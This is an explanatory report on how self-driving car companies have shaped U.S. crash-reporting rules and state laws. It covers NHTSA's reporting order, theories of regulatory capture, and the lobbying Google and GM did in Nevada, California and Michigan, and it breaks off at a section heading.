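# Regulatory Capture and Crash Reporting Rules for Self-Driving Cars

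## Who regulates self-driving cars, and what do companies have to report?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that software drives for part or all of a trip. In the United States, the most visible examples are robotaxis, driverless cars that passengers hail by phone. Waymo, the largest operator, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In September, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Companies reported 927 self-driving car crashes to the federal government in the year before June 2026 (California State Assembly, 2026, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*).

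The companies that build self-driving cars have helped write many of the rules that govern them, including the rules on which crashes they must report. Regulatory capture is, roughly, when an industry repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Judging whether that has happened here means looking at particular rules and particular requests, which requires some knowledge of who regulates what and what a reporting rule contains.

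### Robotaxis and driver assistance

American regulators classify vehicle automation using a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from Level 0, where a human does everything, to Level 5, where software could drive anywhere in any conditions, though no Level 5 car exists. For reporting, the important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3.

Level 2 driver assistance controls steering and speed at the same time, but a human must keep supervising. One example is General Motors' Super Cruise, an option on cars sold to the public. Automated driving systems (ADS) are Levels 3 to 5 and perform the whole driving task within set conditions, such as a certain city, certain roads or certain weather. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, so nobody needs to watch the road inside their service area, and the driver's seat is usually empty. Level 3 also counts as an ADS, though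 a person must sit ready to take over when the car signals.

Level 2 cars and robotaxis fail in different ways and leave different evidence after a crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising a Level 2 car is monotonous and that many drivers come to trust it too much. A robotaxi carries many sensors and usually sends its operator a detailed record of a crash. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and some record or transmit very little, so the manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the federal regulator's public guide to its crash data, warns readers about this difference when comparing manufacturers' crash counts.

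### Who controls what

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal regulator of vehicle safety. It sets safety standards, investigates possible defects and can require a recall. States license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles and decide how insurance and liability work. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes this division of responsibility. It was fairly easy to apply for most of the car's history, because the driver was a person and could be regulated separately from the vehicle. An automated driving system (ADS) is both part of the vehicle and its driver, so the federal and state governments can each plausibly claim authority to regulate it.

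Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal standards. NHTSA can check afterwards, but it does not approve a car's safety before it goes on sale. This is still the rule for autonomous vehicles, although in 2016 the Department of Transportation considered switching them to premarket approval, under which NHTSA would test prototypes itself. The department concluded that NHTSA would need new legal authority and more resources to do this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (2018).

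Manufacturers' certifications have little to do with driving skill. The federal brake standard, for example, sets the distance in which a car must be able to stop. NHTSA considers whether the software applies the brakes at the right moment a separate question, according to the law firm Covington (2026). A first national performance standard for automated vehicles was only beginning to take shape in July 2026, according to another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026).

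Companies don't need prior safety approval, with one large exception. Many of the standards assume a human driver and require things like a brake pedal, so a company that leaves those out has to ask NHTSA for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds vehicles with no manual controls and applied in September 2025 for an exemption that would let it charge for rides. At the end of June 2026 it was still waiting for a decision. Most other Level 4 operators avoid needing an exemption by keeping the steering wheel and pedals.

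A robotaxi with a steering wheel can operate on public roads without any federal official having judged how well it drives. Crash reports are one of the main ways NHTSA learns about its driving once it is in use. In May 2026, for instance, NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, which was running robotaxis in Texas, after reviewing crash reports the company had filed and video of several incidents. A gap in reporting therefore matters more than it would if the regulator tested vehicles before they were deployed.

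By February 2026, 43 states had enacted some law on automated vehicles, with very different requirements for permits and backup drivers. California matters most for this report because it has been the centre of testing and two of its agencies collect data. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deploying self-driving cars. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates them as a passenger service, and a robotaxi company needs its approval to expand commercially.

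### Preemption

Preemption is when a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules on a subject. Federal preemption of state car rules is fairly narrow. Under the U.S. Code's *Relationship to other laws*, once a federal safety standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, any state standard on the same aspect must be identical. Texas, for example, cannot require a shorter stopping distance than the federal standard does. But no federal standard yet covers how well software drives, so a state rule on that subject would not conflict with one.

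This gives companies a reason to want federal rules, because a federal standard, though a burden itself, can displace many state ones. Congress can also preempt state rules more directly. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would override state and local bans on deploying autonomous passenger vehicles, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

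Crash reporting seems to fall outside the existing provision, because a demand for information is not a standard of performance. In practice, federal and state reporting duties overlap, as NHTSA acknowledged in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing its own crash-reporting requirement. NHTSA also said in the notice that one of its aims was to replace "an onerous patchwork" of state law, and that it encourages states to align their reports with the federal ones.

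### The companies and their associations

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the service was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026.

General Motors (GM) owned Cruise, a self-driving car company. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits amid claims that the company had misrepresented the crash to officials. GM stopped funding Cruise in 2024 and kept some of its technology for Super Cruise, GM's driver-assistance system.

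Tesla has products on both sides of the line between Levels 2 and 3, because it sells driver assistance in its cars and also runs a robotaxi service. The service had fewer than 40 vehicles in Austin in May 2026, most with a human monitor aboard, according to the broadcaster Audacy.

Two trade associations appear repeatedly in the rulemaking. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, formerly the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets, represents companies developing self-driving vehicles. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation represents carmakers, many of which sell Level 2 systems and so have reporting duties too.

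### Eight parts of a reporting duty

Since 2021, NHTSA has required certain companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order 2021-01 (the General Order). The version in force is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A reporting rule like this has eight parts: who reports, what triggers a report, the engagement window, the damage threshold, the deadline, the data fields, publication and penalties. A company can try to negotiate any of them, including some that look minor but matter a great deal.

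Under the current federal terms, companies have to report even some minor crashes, and NHTSA publishes the reports. For example, a van might hit a robotaxi from behind at walking pace while the robotaxi waits at a red light in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat. If nobody is hurt and the repair, mostly to a cracked sensor, will cost about $1,200, the company still has to report the crash.

The General Order requires reports only from the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. If the robotaxi's operator were a start-up that NHTSA had not yet added to the list, it would not have to report anything to the agency.

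The trigger is the kind of event that makes a crash reportable. Property damage can be enough for an ADS, but a Level 2 system requires something more serious, such as a deployed air bag or a trip to hospital. If the van had hit a car with Super Cruise switched on and caused only property damage, GM would not have had to report the crash, whatever the repair cost.

The engagement window is the period before a crash in which the system must have been on at some point for the crash to count. NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a safety driver in the robotaxi had switched the software off 20 seconds before the van arrived, the crash would still count, but with a ten-second window it would not. In October 2021, a test car belonging to the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign in California, and NHTSA found that its driving system had shut down less than 2.5 seconds earlier. A rule covering only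 crashes with the system on at impact would have missed this one, even though the software's failure set it off.

The order also sets a damage threshold, currently $1,000 when another vehicle hits a robotaxi in a minor crash. If the van had only scuffed the bumper, causing $800 of damage, the company would not have had to file a federal report. It would have had to report the crash whatever the cost if the robotaxi had rolled backwards into the van. The company estimates the damage itself, since the test is what damage it can reasonably expect. Before June 2025 the order had no minimum, so the company would have had to report the scuff.

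NHTSA designed the new limit to exclude many crashes in which a stationary robotaxi is struck, which are common. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, examined 1,493 crashes reported between July 2021 and June 2025 and found that the vehicle was stopped in about 60% of those where the automated driving system (ADS) was engaged. There is a decent argument for excluding the most minor of these crashes. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds about $1,000, so a similar limit makes robotaxi figures easier to compare with those for human drivers. NHTSA also says that minor crashes rarely give it anything to act on. But a car hit from behind can have helped cause the crash. NHTSA investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking after several rear-end collisions, and Cruise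 recalled its software. A series of $800 crashes might reveal a problem like this, even though a single one would not.

If the company learns of the $1,200 collision on 3 September, its report is due on 15 October. NHTSA updates its public files monthly, so the public would normally wait at least six weeks to see the report. If a passenger had gone to hospital, the company would have had five days to file it.

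The federal form covers the vehicle, the road and the course of the crash, but not vehicle miles traveled, the distance a fleet has driven. Without that distance, nobody can turn a count of crashes into a crash rate. A reader could learn that the Austin robotaxi was hit but not whether its operator's cars get hit often. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. IIHS found that the other companies did not, so it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

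The public does not see everything that companies report to NHTSA. The agency posts the reports, but a company may ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information, including the narrative, which is the written account of what happened. When a Tesla robotaxi in Austin hit a fixed object at 9 mph in a construction zone, Tesla reported the crash but redacted the narrative. If the narrative of the imagined collision were also redacted, the public file would show only a month, a city and some boxes about damage and movement, with no explanation.

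The last part is penalties, which determine how far the other seven parts bind companies. A late or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA also runs a voluntary program in which companies describe their own safety measures, with no fine for not taking part. Between 2017 and March 2026, 33 companies took part, and 24 of their disclosures were public.

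Crash totals are therefore hard to interpret unless you know which reporting rule produced them. The CPUC counts any contact, however minor, so its figures would include even the $800 scuff if it happened in San Francisco. Waymo reported 291 California collisions to the commission for the second quarter of 2026, or about 97 a month. Its federal reports for June, which cover every state where it operates, totaled 68, according to EVwire's (2026) tally of the filings. One month is limited evidence, but the California figure is higher even though it covers a smaller area, and the most likely reason is the CPUC's lower reporting threshold.

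## What counts as regulatory capture?

A company that has to report its crashes usually wants a higher damage threshold, a longer deadline and fewer fields on the form. If a regulator agrees to these changes, the company may have captured the regulator, or it may have had a good argument. Scholars have disagreed for decades about how to tell the difference.

### Stigler's argument

The best-known account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, and that the rules work mainly for its benefit. Many economists at the time assumed instead that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though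 it has become closely identified with the idea.

Stigler argued that when a government gives an industry cash, the subsidy attracts new firms, and the existing ones have to share it. A rule that keeps new firms out avoids this problem, so he predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. One of his examples was the limit on oil imports, which cost Americans $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. By his figures, the oil industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive if refiners had not had to share it with every newcomer.

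Stigler also explained why voters put up with this. Five billion dollars came to about $24 per American, hardly enough to justify spending a day studying oil policy. Refiners gained enough from the quota to justify a great deal of lobbying. Voters also can't vote on oil quotas separately. Every few years they choose a representative based on many issues, most of which they know little about. A representative who refuses favors to ten large industries makes ten well-funded enemies and earns little gratitude from voters. Stigler wrote that political parties need votes and resources, and that an industry that wants a rule must be ready to supply both.

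Stigler tested the theory on state weight limits for trucks. By the early 1930s railroads were losing freight to trucks, and every state regulated truck weights. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, he found that limits on four-wheeled trucks were looser where farms had many trucks, where railroads ran longer hauls that trucks could not easily take over, and where roads were better. The link with road quality can be explained without capture, since heavy trucks damage poor roads. His data on which occupations won state licensing early gave weaker support, and more than half of the relationships he tested in that data were not statistically significant.

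A critique in ProMarket, a publication of the Chicago research center named after Stigler, lists five weaknesses in his article, starting with overclaiming. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarizes a milder version of the theory by the economist Sam Peltzman. A rule can make people safer and still favor large firms, which can more easily afford to comply. Drug approval is one example, and crash reporting could be another. Alphabet can easily afford a team to file reports on time, while a start-up with 30 employees may struggle, even if nobody had start-ups in mind when writing the rule.

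### A stricter standard

Stigler thought researchers should infer a rule's purpose from its effects. If limits on trucks helped the railroads, that was probably their purpose. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this reasoning. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for beneficiaries will find some.

On their definition, capture happens when regulation repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Anyone claiming capture should be able to show three things:

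- a defensible account of the public interest, specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Someone who calls a rule captured without saying what the public interest is tells us little more than that they dislike the rule. For crash reporting, a reasonable account of the public interest might be that regulators and the public should get enough information to spot dangerous faults and compare fleets, at a cost proportionate to what they learn. Someone could dispute this, perhaps by showing that regulators find faults just as quickly from other sources.

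The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Motive isn't enough, since nearly every company has one. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest of any American agency to meeting all three requirements. It let in no new major airlines between its creation in 1938 and 1971. Even in that case, they consider the proof that the airlines caused the policy incomplete.

Those who favor a high standard of proof for capture accept that it will miss some real cases, but think people claim capture too often. Companies seldom publish their intentions, and a private meeting may leave no record, so a failure to prove capture does not rule it out.

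Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. An industry can shift a rule heavily in its own favor, and the public may still be better off with the rule than without it. If companies persuaded a regulator to drop half the fields on a crash form, the other half might still be worth collecting.

### Keeping rivals out and weakening the rules

Stigler was mainly concerned with entry-barrier capture, in which established companies obtain rules that keep competitors out. General Motors' model state bill, which would have reserved driverless fleets for carmakers, may be an example. Carpenter and Moss contrast this with weakening capture (their term is "corrosive capture"), in which companies get their own duties removed, reduced or left unenforced. NHTSA's 2025 decision to stop collecting reports of some minor crashes would be an example if companies caused it and the lost reports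 were useful.

In the closing chapter of the same book, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that capture that weakens regulation is probably now considerably more common than capture that creates barriers to entry. One likely reason is that lower costs benefit every firm in an industry, so they can all lobby for the same thing, whereas a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others.

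Preemption can weaken rules too. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the national lenders they supervised. A federal crash-reporting law would raise a similar concern if it overrode California's and required less information.

The idea of capture is somewhat hard to apply to legislatures. Carpenter and Moss suggest that weakening a rule is less likely to count as capture when elected legislators do it than when an agency does, because voters can remove legislators. But they also describe legislation as one of the main routes to capture, and a hard one to reverse, since an agency can do little to redirect a law that already favors the industry. Both points matter here because much of the law on self-driving cars comes from state legislatures.

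### How companies exert influence

The most detailed study of how this works in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It draws on 17 interviews held in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, mostly in the United States. The researchers approached nobody who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewees described what they thought regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then chose the channels of influence they thought mattered most from a table of possible ones.

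One way companies can influence a law is by drafting it. A think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that the period before a bill is proposed may be the most important, because it determines the form the law will take. If a company supplies the first draft of a reporting bill, the company's definition of a "crash" may pass through several committees unquestioned.

Companies also supply technical knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, who in technology are often the dominant companies. This gives companies a say in which problems get discussed and how to measure them. Experts raised this kind of agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have better statistics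 than anyone else in the room.

Companies can also gain influence by hiring former officials, who bring contacts and inside knowledge. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He joined the AI start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. The prospect of a job can also affect officials while they are still in government, though the interviewees disagreed about how much this mattered in AI policy.

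Campaign money came up as important in only four interviews. One expert cited the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement that it would fund candidates who shared its views and oppose those who did not. The expert said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company can therefore influence a legislator without donating anything, if the legislator believes the company might fund an opponent.

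Finally, a company can control the data that a regulator depends on. This came up in nine interviews, and the examples included OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. A company that holds the data can also argue that there isn't enough evidence to justify a rule. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how industries have used this argument to delay regulation. Control of data may be the most important channel for capture in self-driving cars, because NHTSA relies heavily on reports that the companies write themselves. Aircraft regulators face a similar problem, since Boeing's own employees help certify its planes.

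### What the studies of AI policy found

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about industry influence. They mostly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the kind of capture Stigler described. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation. This makes Carpenter and Moss's first requirement harder to apply, because people who disagree about the public interest will also disagree about whether a policy has moved away from it.

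The counts show the number of interviews in which a channel came up as important. They don't measure how much the channel changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and the study covered general-purpose AI, with no examples from self-driving cars. It is useful here mainly as a list of channels to check for capture.

Two later studies used documents instead of interviews. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments about AI that companies, universities and others had sent to federal agencies. They wanted to know whether businesses gain an advantage by supplying more technical evidence than anyone else. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little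 sign of companies capturing regulators through public comments alone.

This is decent evidence against one version of the theory, but it has limits. Citations are a poor measure of a company's own engineering data, and the researchers removed reports attached to comments, which might contain some of that data. Trade associations, which usually speak for industry, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may be leaving part of the work to them. Comments are also public, so studying them cannot show what happens in private meetings.

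Birhane, Angius and colleagues took a broader approach in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The results depended heavily on the articles' source. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 sampled from Reuters. Two people coded each article, and before discussion they agreed exactly on only 21 of the 100.

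Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not show an effect on regulation. Their list also includes companies breaking existing laws, which would meet Carpenter and Moss's definition only if it changed the law or how officials applied it. The study is better evidence that reporters often describe these tactics than that the tactics work.

### The case for industry participation

Companies have information that regulators need. An engineer at a robotaxi company can tell a regulator what the car records in the seconds before a crash, how reliable each measurement is and what it would cost to report. For this reason, Wei and colleagues regard some industry involvement as inevitable and desirable. Moss and Carpenter describe theoretical work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty that reached a similar conclusion. In a complicated field, a regulator honestly pursuing the public interest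 may still have to rely on the industry for information, and its decisions may then favor the industry. The public can still be better off than if the regulator banned the activity or left it alone.

A reporting rule written without this knowledge can do harm. Suppose a state requires companies to report every "significant" crash but does not define the word. One company reports each scraped bumper, while another reports only crashes in which an air bag goes off. The first will appear more dangerous because it disclosed more. Officials will also spend hours reading about bumpers when they could have been studying a crash that revealed a software fault. Someone who works with crash records would probably have spotted the problem in the draft.

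But a reporting rule can also make a regulator less dependent on companies. Wei and colleagues suggest reporting and monitoring requirements as a remedy for companies' control over information. If a company weakens a reporting rule, the regulator loses evidence it could use to judge the company's next request. So the regulator has good reason to take companies' technical advice on the reporting form, but to be careful about letting them decide which crashes must be reported.

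### Why getting what you asked for isn't proof

Carpenter and Moss list several ways an industry can benefit from a rule without having captured the regulator. It might have made a mistake, or its policy might have drifted for internal reasons. The benefit could also be a coincidence or a by-product of a rule that serves the public.

Historians have revised their view of some well-known cases. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition. Later writers treated this as a classic case of capture, but Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence in the record that broadcasters had applied improper pressure. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio makers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and reception good.

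Agencies also reject requests more often than a list of successful ones would suggest. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the times agencies cited public comments, they did not change the binding text. Love argues that agencies often discuss comments to defend their decisions in court. NHTSA may therefore discuss a company's letter at length without granting any of its requests.

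It is hard to tell how much a company influenced a rule, even when the rule matches its request. Companies may ask for changes they already expect regulators to make, or ask for more than they want so that a partial refusal still gets them what they wanted. Counting granted requests could therefore overstate their influence in the first case and understate it in the second.

### A four-part test

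Researchers have no agreed way of measuring capture, as another article in ProMarket notes. Carpenter and Moss's requirements do, however, suggest four questions about any change to a reporting rule:

1. What did the company request? Letters, draft bills and meeting records can answer this, and their dates matter, because a request cannot have caused a decision that came before it.
2. What text resulted? The comparison should include the old wording, the wording the company wanted and the final wording.
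3. What reason did the regulator give? A reason that outsiders can check against data counts for more than a general statement about burden.
4. Did the change lose safety information? This means identifying what the old reports would have revealed that the new ones don't.

Suppose a carmaker asks NHTSA to shorten the engagement window from 30 seconds to ten, and the agency does so six months later. NHTSA might explain that it checked several years of reports for crashes in which the software was last engaged 10 to 30 seconds before impact, and found none that the software had helped cause. If other researchers can repeat that check, the change loses little information and capture is a poor explanation. The case for capture is much stronger if NHTSA mentions only the cost of paperwork and the old reports include several crashes in which the software handed back control 15 seconds before impact,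 though other causes would still have to be ruled out.

### Rival explanations

Thin staffing can look like capture. An agency with few engineers may stop requiring a report because nobody has time to read it. If staffing is the reason, the agency should also be falling behind on other work and cutting reports that no company complained about. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that technology companies had broken some rules for as long as ten years because enforcement officials lacked the understanding and capacity to stop them. But thin staffing and capture can overlap, since an industry can lobby to keep an agency's budget small.

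Competition between states for investment can also lead to light reporting rules without capture. A governor who wants test fleets and engineering jobs may offer such rules before any company asks for them. Birhane and colleagues cite a similar case in Germany, where authorities discussed withdrawing laws to keep the country attractive to technology companies. Officials who act for this reason will probably talk about jobs and what neighboring states allow. But if a company has threatened to leave unless the rules change, the threat is industry action and counts toward capture.

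The regulator and the company may also honestly agree that a measure was poor. The best sign of this is when people with nothing to gain from lighter reporting requirements, such as academic researchers or road-safety groups, had made the same complaint. A regulator that thought a measure was misleading would normally look for a better one, so dropping it without a replacement needs more explanation.

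## How did companies shape state self-driving laws?

In 2010, no American state had a law about self-driving cars. Google was already testing them in California with a safety driver at the wheel, and they had covered more than 100,000 miles by January 2011. People disagreed about whether this was legal. *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (Pritchard, 2014), an Associated Press account of the company's lobbying, says driverless cars were almost certainly illegal at the time. Calo (2011) argued in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars* that a car may drive itself if no law forbids it.

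Google asked states to regulate self-driving cars, which companies rarely do with their own technology. It wanted laws in place before a bad accident happened, because a first law written in response to one might set the technology back by years.

### Google and Nevada's 2011 law

In January 2011, at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, the lobbyist and former state legislator David Goldwater advised one of the leaders of Google's self-driving car project to avoid California's politics and start in Nevada, where regulation would be light, and Google hired him.

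By April, Nevada's Assembly was considering Assembly Bill 511 (AB 511). Its transportation committee had combined two requests for bills, according to the committee's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011). A lobbyist for General Motors presented the provisions on parking for electric cars, and Goldwater presented those on self-driving cars. Goldwater said the law could attract engineering and manufacturing to Nevada, and that the state's DMV would handle safety. Members asked him about insurance, jobs and whether a car could take children to their grandmother's house. Nobody asked what a company would have to report after a crash, and nobody spoke against the bill.

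There is good evidence that Google proposed this law. The Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada is riding shotgun in self-driving car industry* described Nevada as acting "at the behest of Google". A post at UMBC, a Maryland university, quotes a New York Times report that Google hired Goldwater to promote the measure and a second one that would have let people text in self-driving cars. The evidence that Google wrote the bill's text is weaker. The minutes do not name who made the two requests, and the DMV supplied its own amendment to limit its costs.

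Google's influence on the detailed rules is better documented. AB 511 left these to the DMV, whose staff had only a few months to write them and knew little about the technology. The department's head, Bruce Breslow, was an enthusiast who shelved other projects to free up the $200,000 he needed. David Estrada, a lawyer at Google, travelled from San Francisco for the drafting meetings, and Breslow said Estrada's suggestions made the rules far shorter and less onerous. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told Pritchard that at one session Google, rather than the DMV, responded to suggestions from carmakers' representatives, and that "it wasn't always clear who was leading."

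This case has the clearest evidence of any state case that a company helped draft rules. But the DMV plainly needed the help, and Breslow already wanted the project to succeed before Estrada arrived. Pritchard does not list Estrada's suggestions, so we can't tell whether any of them removed a reporting requirement.

### California's 2012 law

Google used the same approach in California. In January 2012 it met Alex Padilla, a state senator with an engineering degree, and he agreed to introduce SB 1298. He rode to the press conference in a Google car. Padilla said Nevada's law helped him persuade his colleagues, because nobody in the state government wanted a flagship company to move jobs elsewhere.

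Officially, the bill was Padilla's own idea. The California Senate's *Autonomous vehicles* (2012), the final analysis before the vote, lists the bill's source as "Author", where it would normally name whoever proposed the bill. Some people in the Capitol thought Padilla listened mostly to Google, but he replied that his office made the decisions. The record shows that Google lobbied for the bill from the beginning, but not that it wrote the text.

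As introduced in February, the bill in the California Legislature's *Vehicles* (2012) would have required the Highway Patrol to adopt safety standards for self-driving cars. By April, it would have had manufacturers certify their own cars and allowed the Highway Patrol only to recommend further requirements to the legislature. The final law, in September, restored some of the state's control by giving the DMV until January 2015 to write rules and requiring its approval before a manufacturer could move beyond testing.

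One clause in the April draft would have kept out competitors by allowing a company to test in California only if it had already driven 10,000 miles on roads with its system switched on. Within weeks, Cornwell (2012) pointed out in *Autonomous vehicles*, an analysis for the Senate's transportation committee, that a new company would have no legal way to drive those miles in California. Google, which supported the bill, had passed 100,000 miles more than a year earlier. The clause may have been an attempt at entry-barrier capture, but nothing in the analysis shows that Google asked for it, and it was gone by June.

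Google fought harder to keep provisions that might allow cars to operate with nobody inside. In June Howard Posner, who analyzed the bill for the Assembly, recommended removing them. His analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2012), argued that a later legislature could authorize driverless operation once people had seen the cars work safely with drivers. A Google representative told the committee that removing the provisions would send developers elsewhere, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Says California Legislators Could Drive Away Robotic Cars*. Posner later recalled hearing that Padilla didn't want to remove them, "which in my mind meant Google was not willing to do that."

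The final law kept the driverless provisions, but it let the DMV impose extra requirements and made it hold public hearings on its rules for driverless cars. Posner had also suggested that an independent body evaluate test results, since a company's statement that it had tested a car "provides no assurance" of safety. The law only allowed the DMV to consult outside experts. The legislature accepted his proposal that manufacturers tell buyers what data a car collects.

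Carmakers did less well than Google. They opposed the bill because it did not protect them from lawsuits if Google's equipment failed on a car they had built. Trial lawyers successfully lobbied against that protection. But a company that lost in one state could try again in another, and Nevada granted carmakers similar protection in 2013, as did Michigan in 2016.

Cornwell had also asked how anyone would report an accident if the person who switched the system on was far away, perhaps in another state. The final law did not answer this. It required cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and manufacturers to keep that data for three years, but it did not require them to send it to anyone. The California Legislature left any reporting duty to the DMV, which later required reports of crashes and disengagements.

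The lack of a crash-reporting requirement is poor evidence that regulatory capture weakened the bill. Neither the April nor the June draft required crash reports, so Google had no such clause to remove. The requirement to store crash data appeared between those two drafts, while Google was supporting the bill.

### General Motors and the SAVE Act

GM wanted a law that limited who could run driverless cars. It began in its home state, Michigan, where the legislature passed the Safe Autonomous Vehicle (SAVE) Act in 2016. The act allows only motor vehicle manufacturers to run a SAVE project, which is a fleet of self-driving cars that the public can hail for rides.

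The *Michigan Vehicle Code* lets a qualifying manufacturer choose where its self-driving cars will operate and start as soon as it has notified the state, without waiting for approval. The company must first certify that it is a manufacturer, that it owns or controls the cars, and that they have the right equipment and can obey traffic law. In return, it must insure the cars and accept liability when the driving system is at fault.

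Google, whose self-driving car project became Waymo in December 2016, did not make cars. After Google complained, the legislature passed a compromise bill meant to let technology companies take part. Smith thought the compromise was badly worded and its effect unclear, according to the Associated Press investigation *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested* (Lowy, 2017).

In early 2017 legislators introduced similar bills in Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts and Tennessee, all without the compromise. The wording suggests a shared template. Michigan's law lists the places where a fleet might operate, including university campuses, areas run by regional authorities and developments that cater to senior citizens. The Maryland General Assembly's bill, *Vehicle Laws* (2017), has nearly the same list, including the developments for senior citizens.

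Maryland's version was in some ways stricter than Michigan's. It required a company to manufacture self-driving vehicles in the United States, to have driven at least a million miles on public roads with a test driver and the system on, and to have $10 million of insurance. Nobody could use a self-driving system on a Maryland road outside a SAVE project. These rules would have excluded a start-up that installed its software in another manufacturer's cars, as well as a carmaker that had only just begun testing. The state's official analysis, the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Vehicle Laws* (2017), nevertheless listed the bill's effect on small businesses as "None".

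#### GM's role and its denial

GM lobbyist Harry Lightsey told Lowy, "These bills aren't being introduced at GM's urging," and said the sponsors were acting on their own. Several legislators contradicted him. Mike Zalewski, a state representative in Illinois, said he sponsored a bill after GM sought him out. William Ferguson, a Maryland senator, said he introduced his at GM's urging, partly because he hoped the company would expand a transmission plant near Baltimore. He said GM's lobbyists had told him the company would look more favorably on expanding in Maryland if the law let it test and develop self-driving cars more freely. After the Associated Press asked GM about the plant, Ferguson clarified that the company had made no explicit promise.

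GM had also given money to some of the sponsors:

| Recipient | State | GM contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Zalewski, House sponsor | Illinois | $2,000 |
| Tom Demmer, House co-sponsor | Illinois | $2,500 |
| Martin Sandoval, Senate sponsor | Illinois | $3,500 |
| Mark Green, Senate sponsor (through his political action committee) | Tennessee | $3,000 |
| William Lamberth, House sponsor | Tennessee | $2,000 |

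The contributions total $13,000, a small sum for a carmaker or a campaign. Lamberth received his a month before introducing the bill, but said the two were unconnected. Zalewski also denied any link, and The Truth About Cars' *GM Lobbyist Says Company Doesn't Push Bills, Lawmakers Disagree* found that trade unions had given him more than GM had. The contributions are much weaker evidence of influence than the legislators' own accounts of who asked them to act. Ferguson's hopes for the plant suggest that jobs mattered more, at least in Maryland. GM could also call on its dealerships across the country, many of which have close ties to local politicians.

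#### The argument about safety

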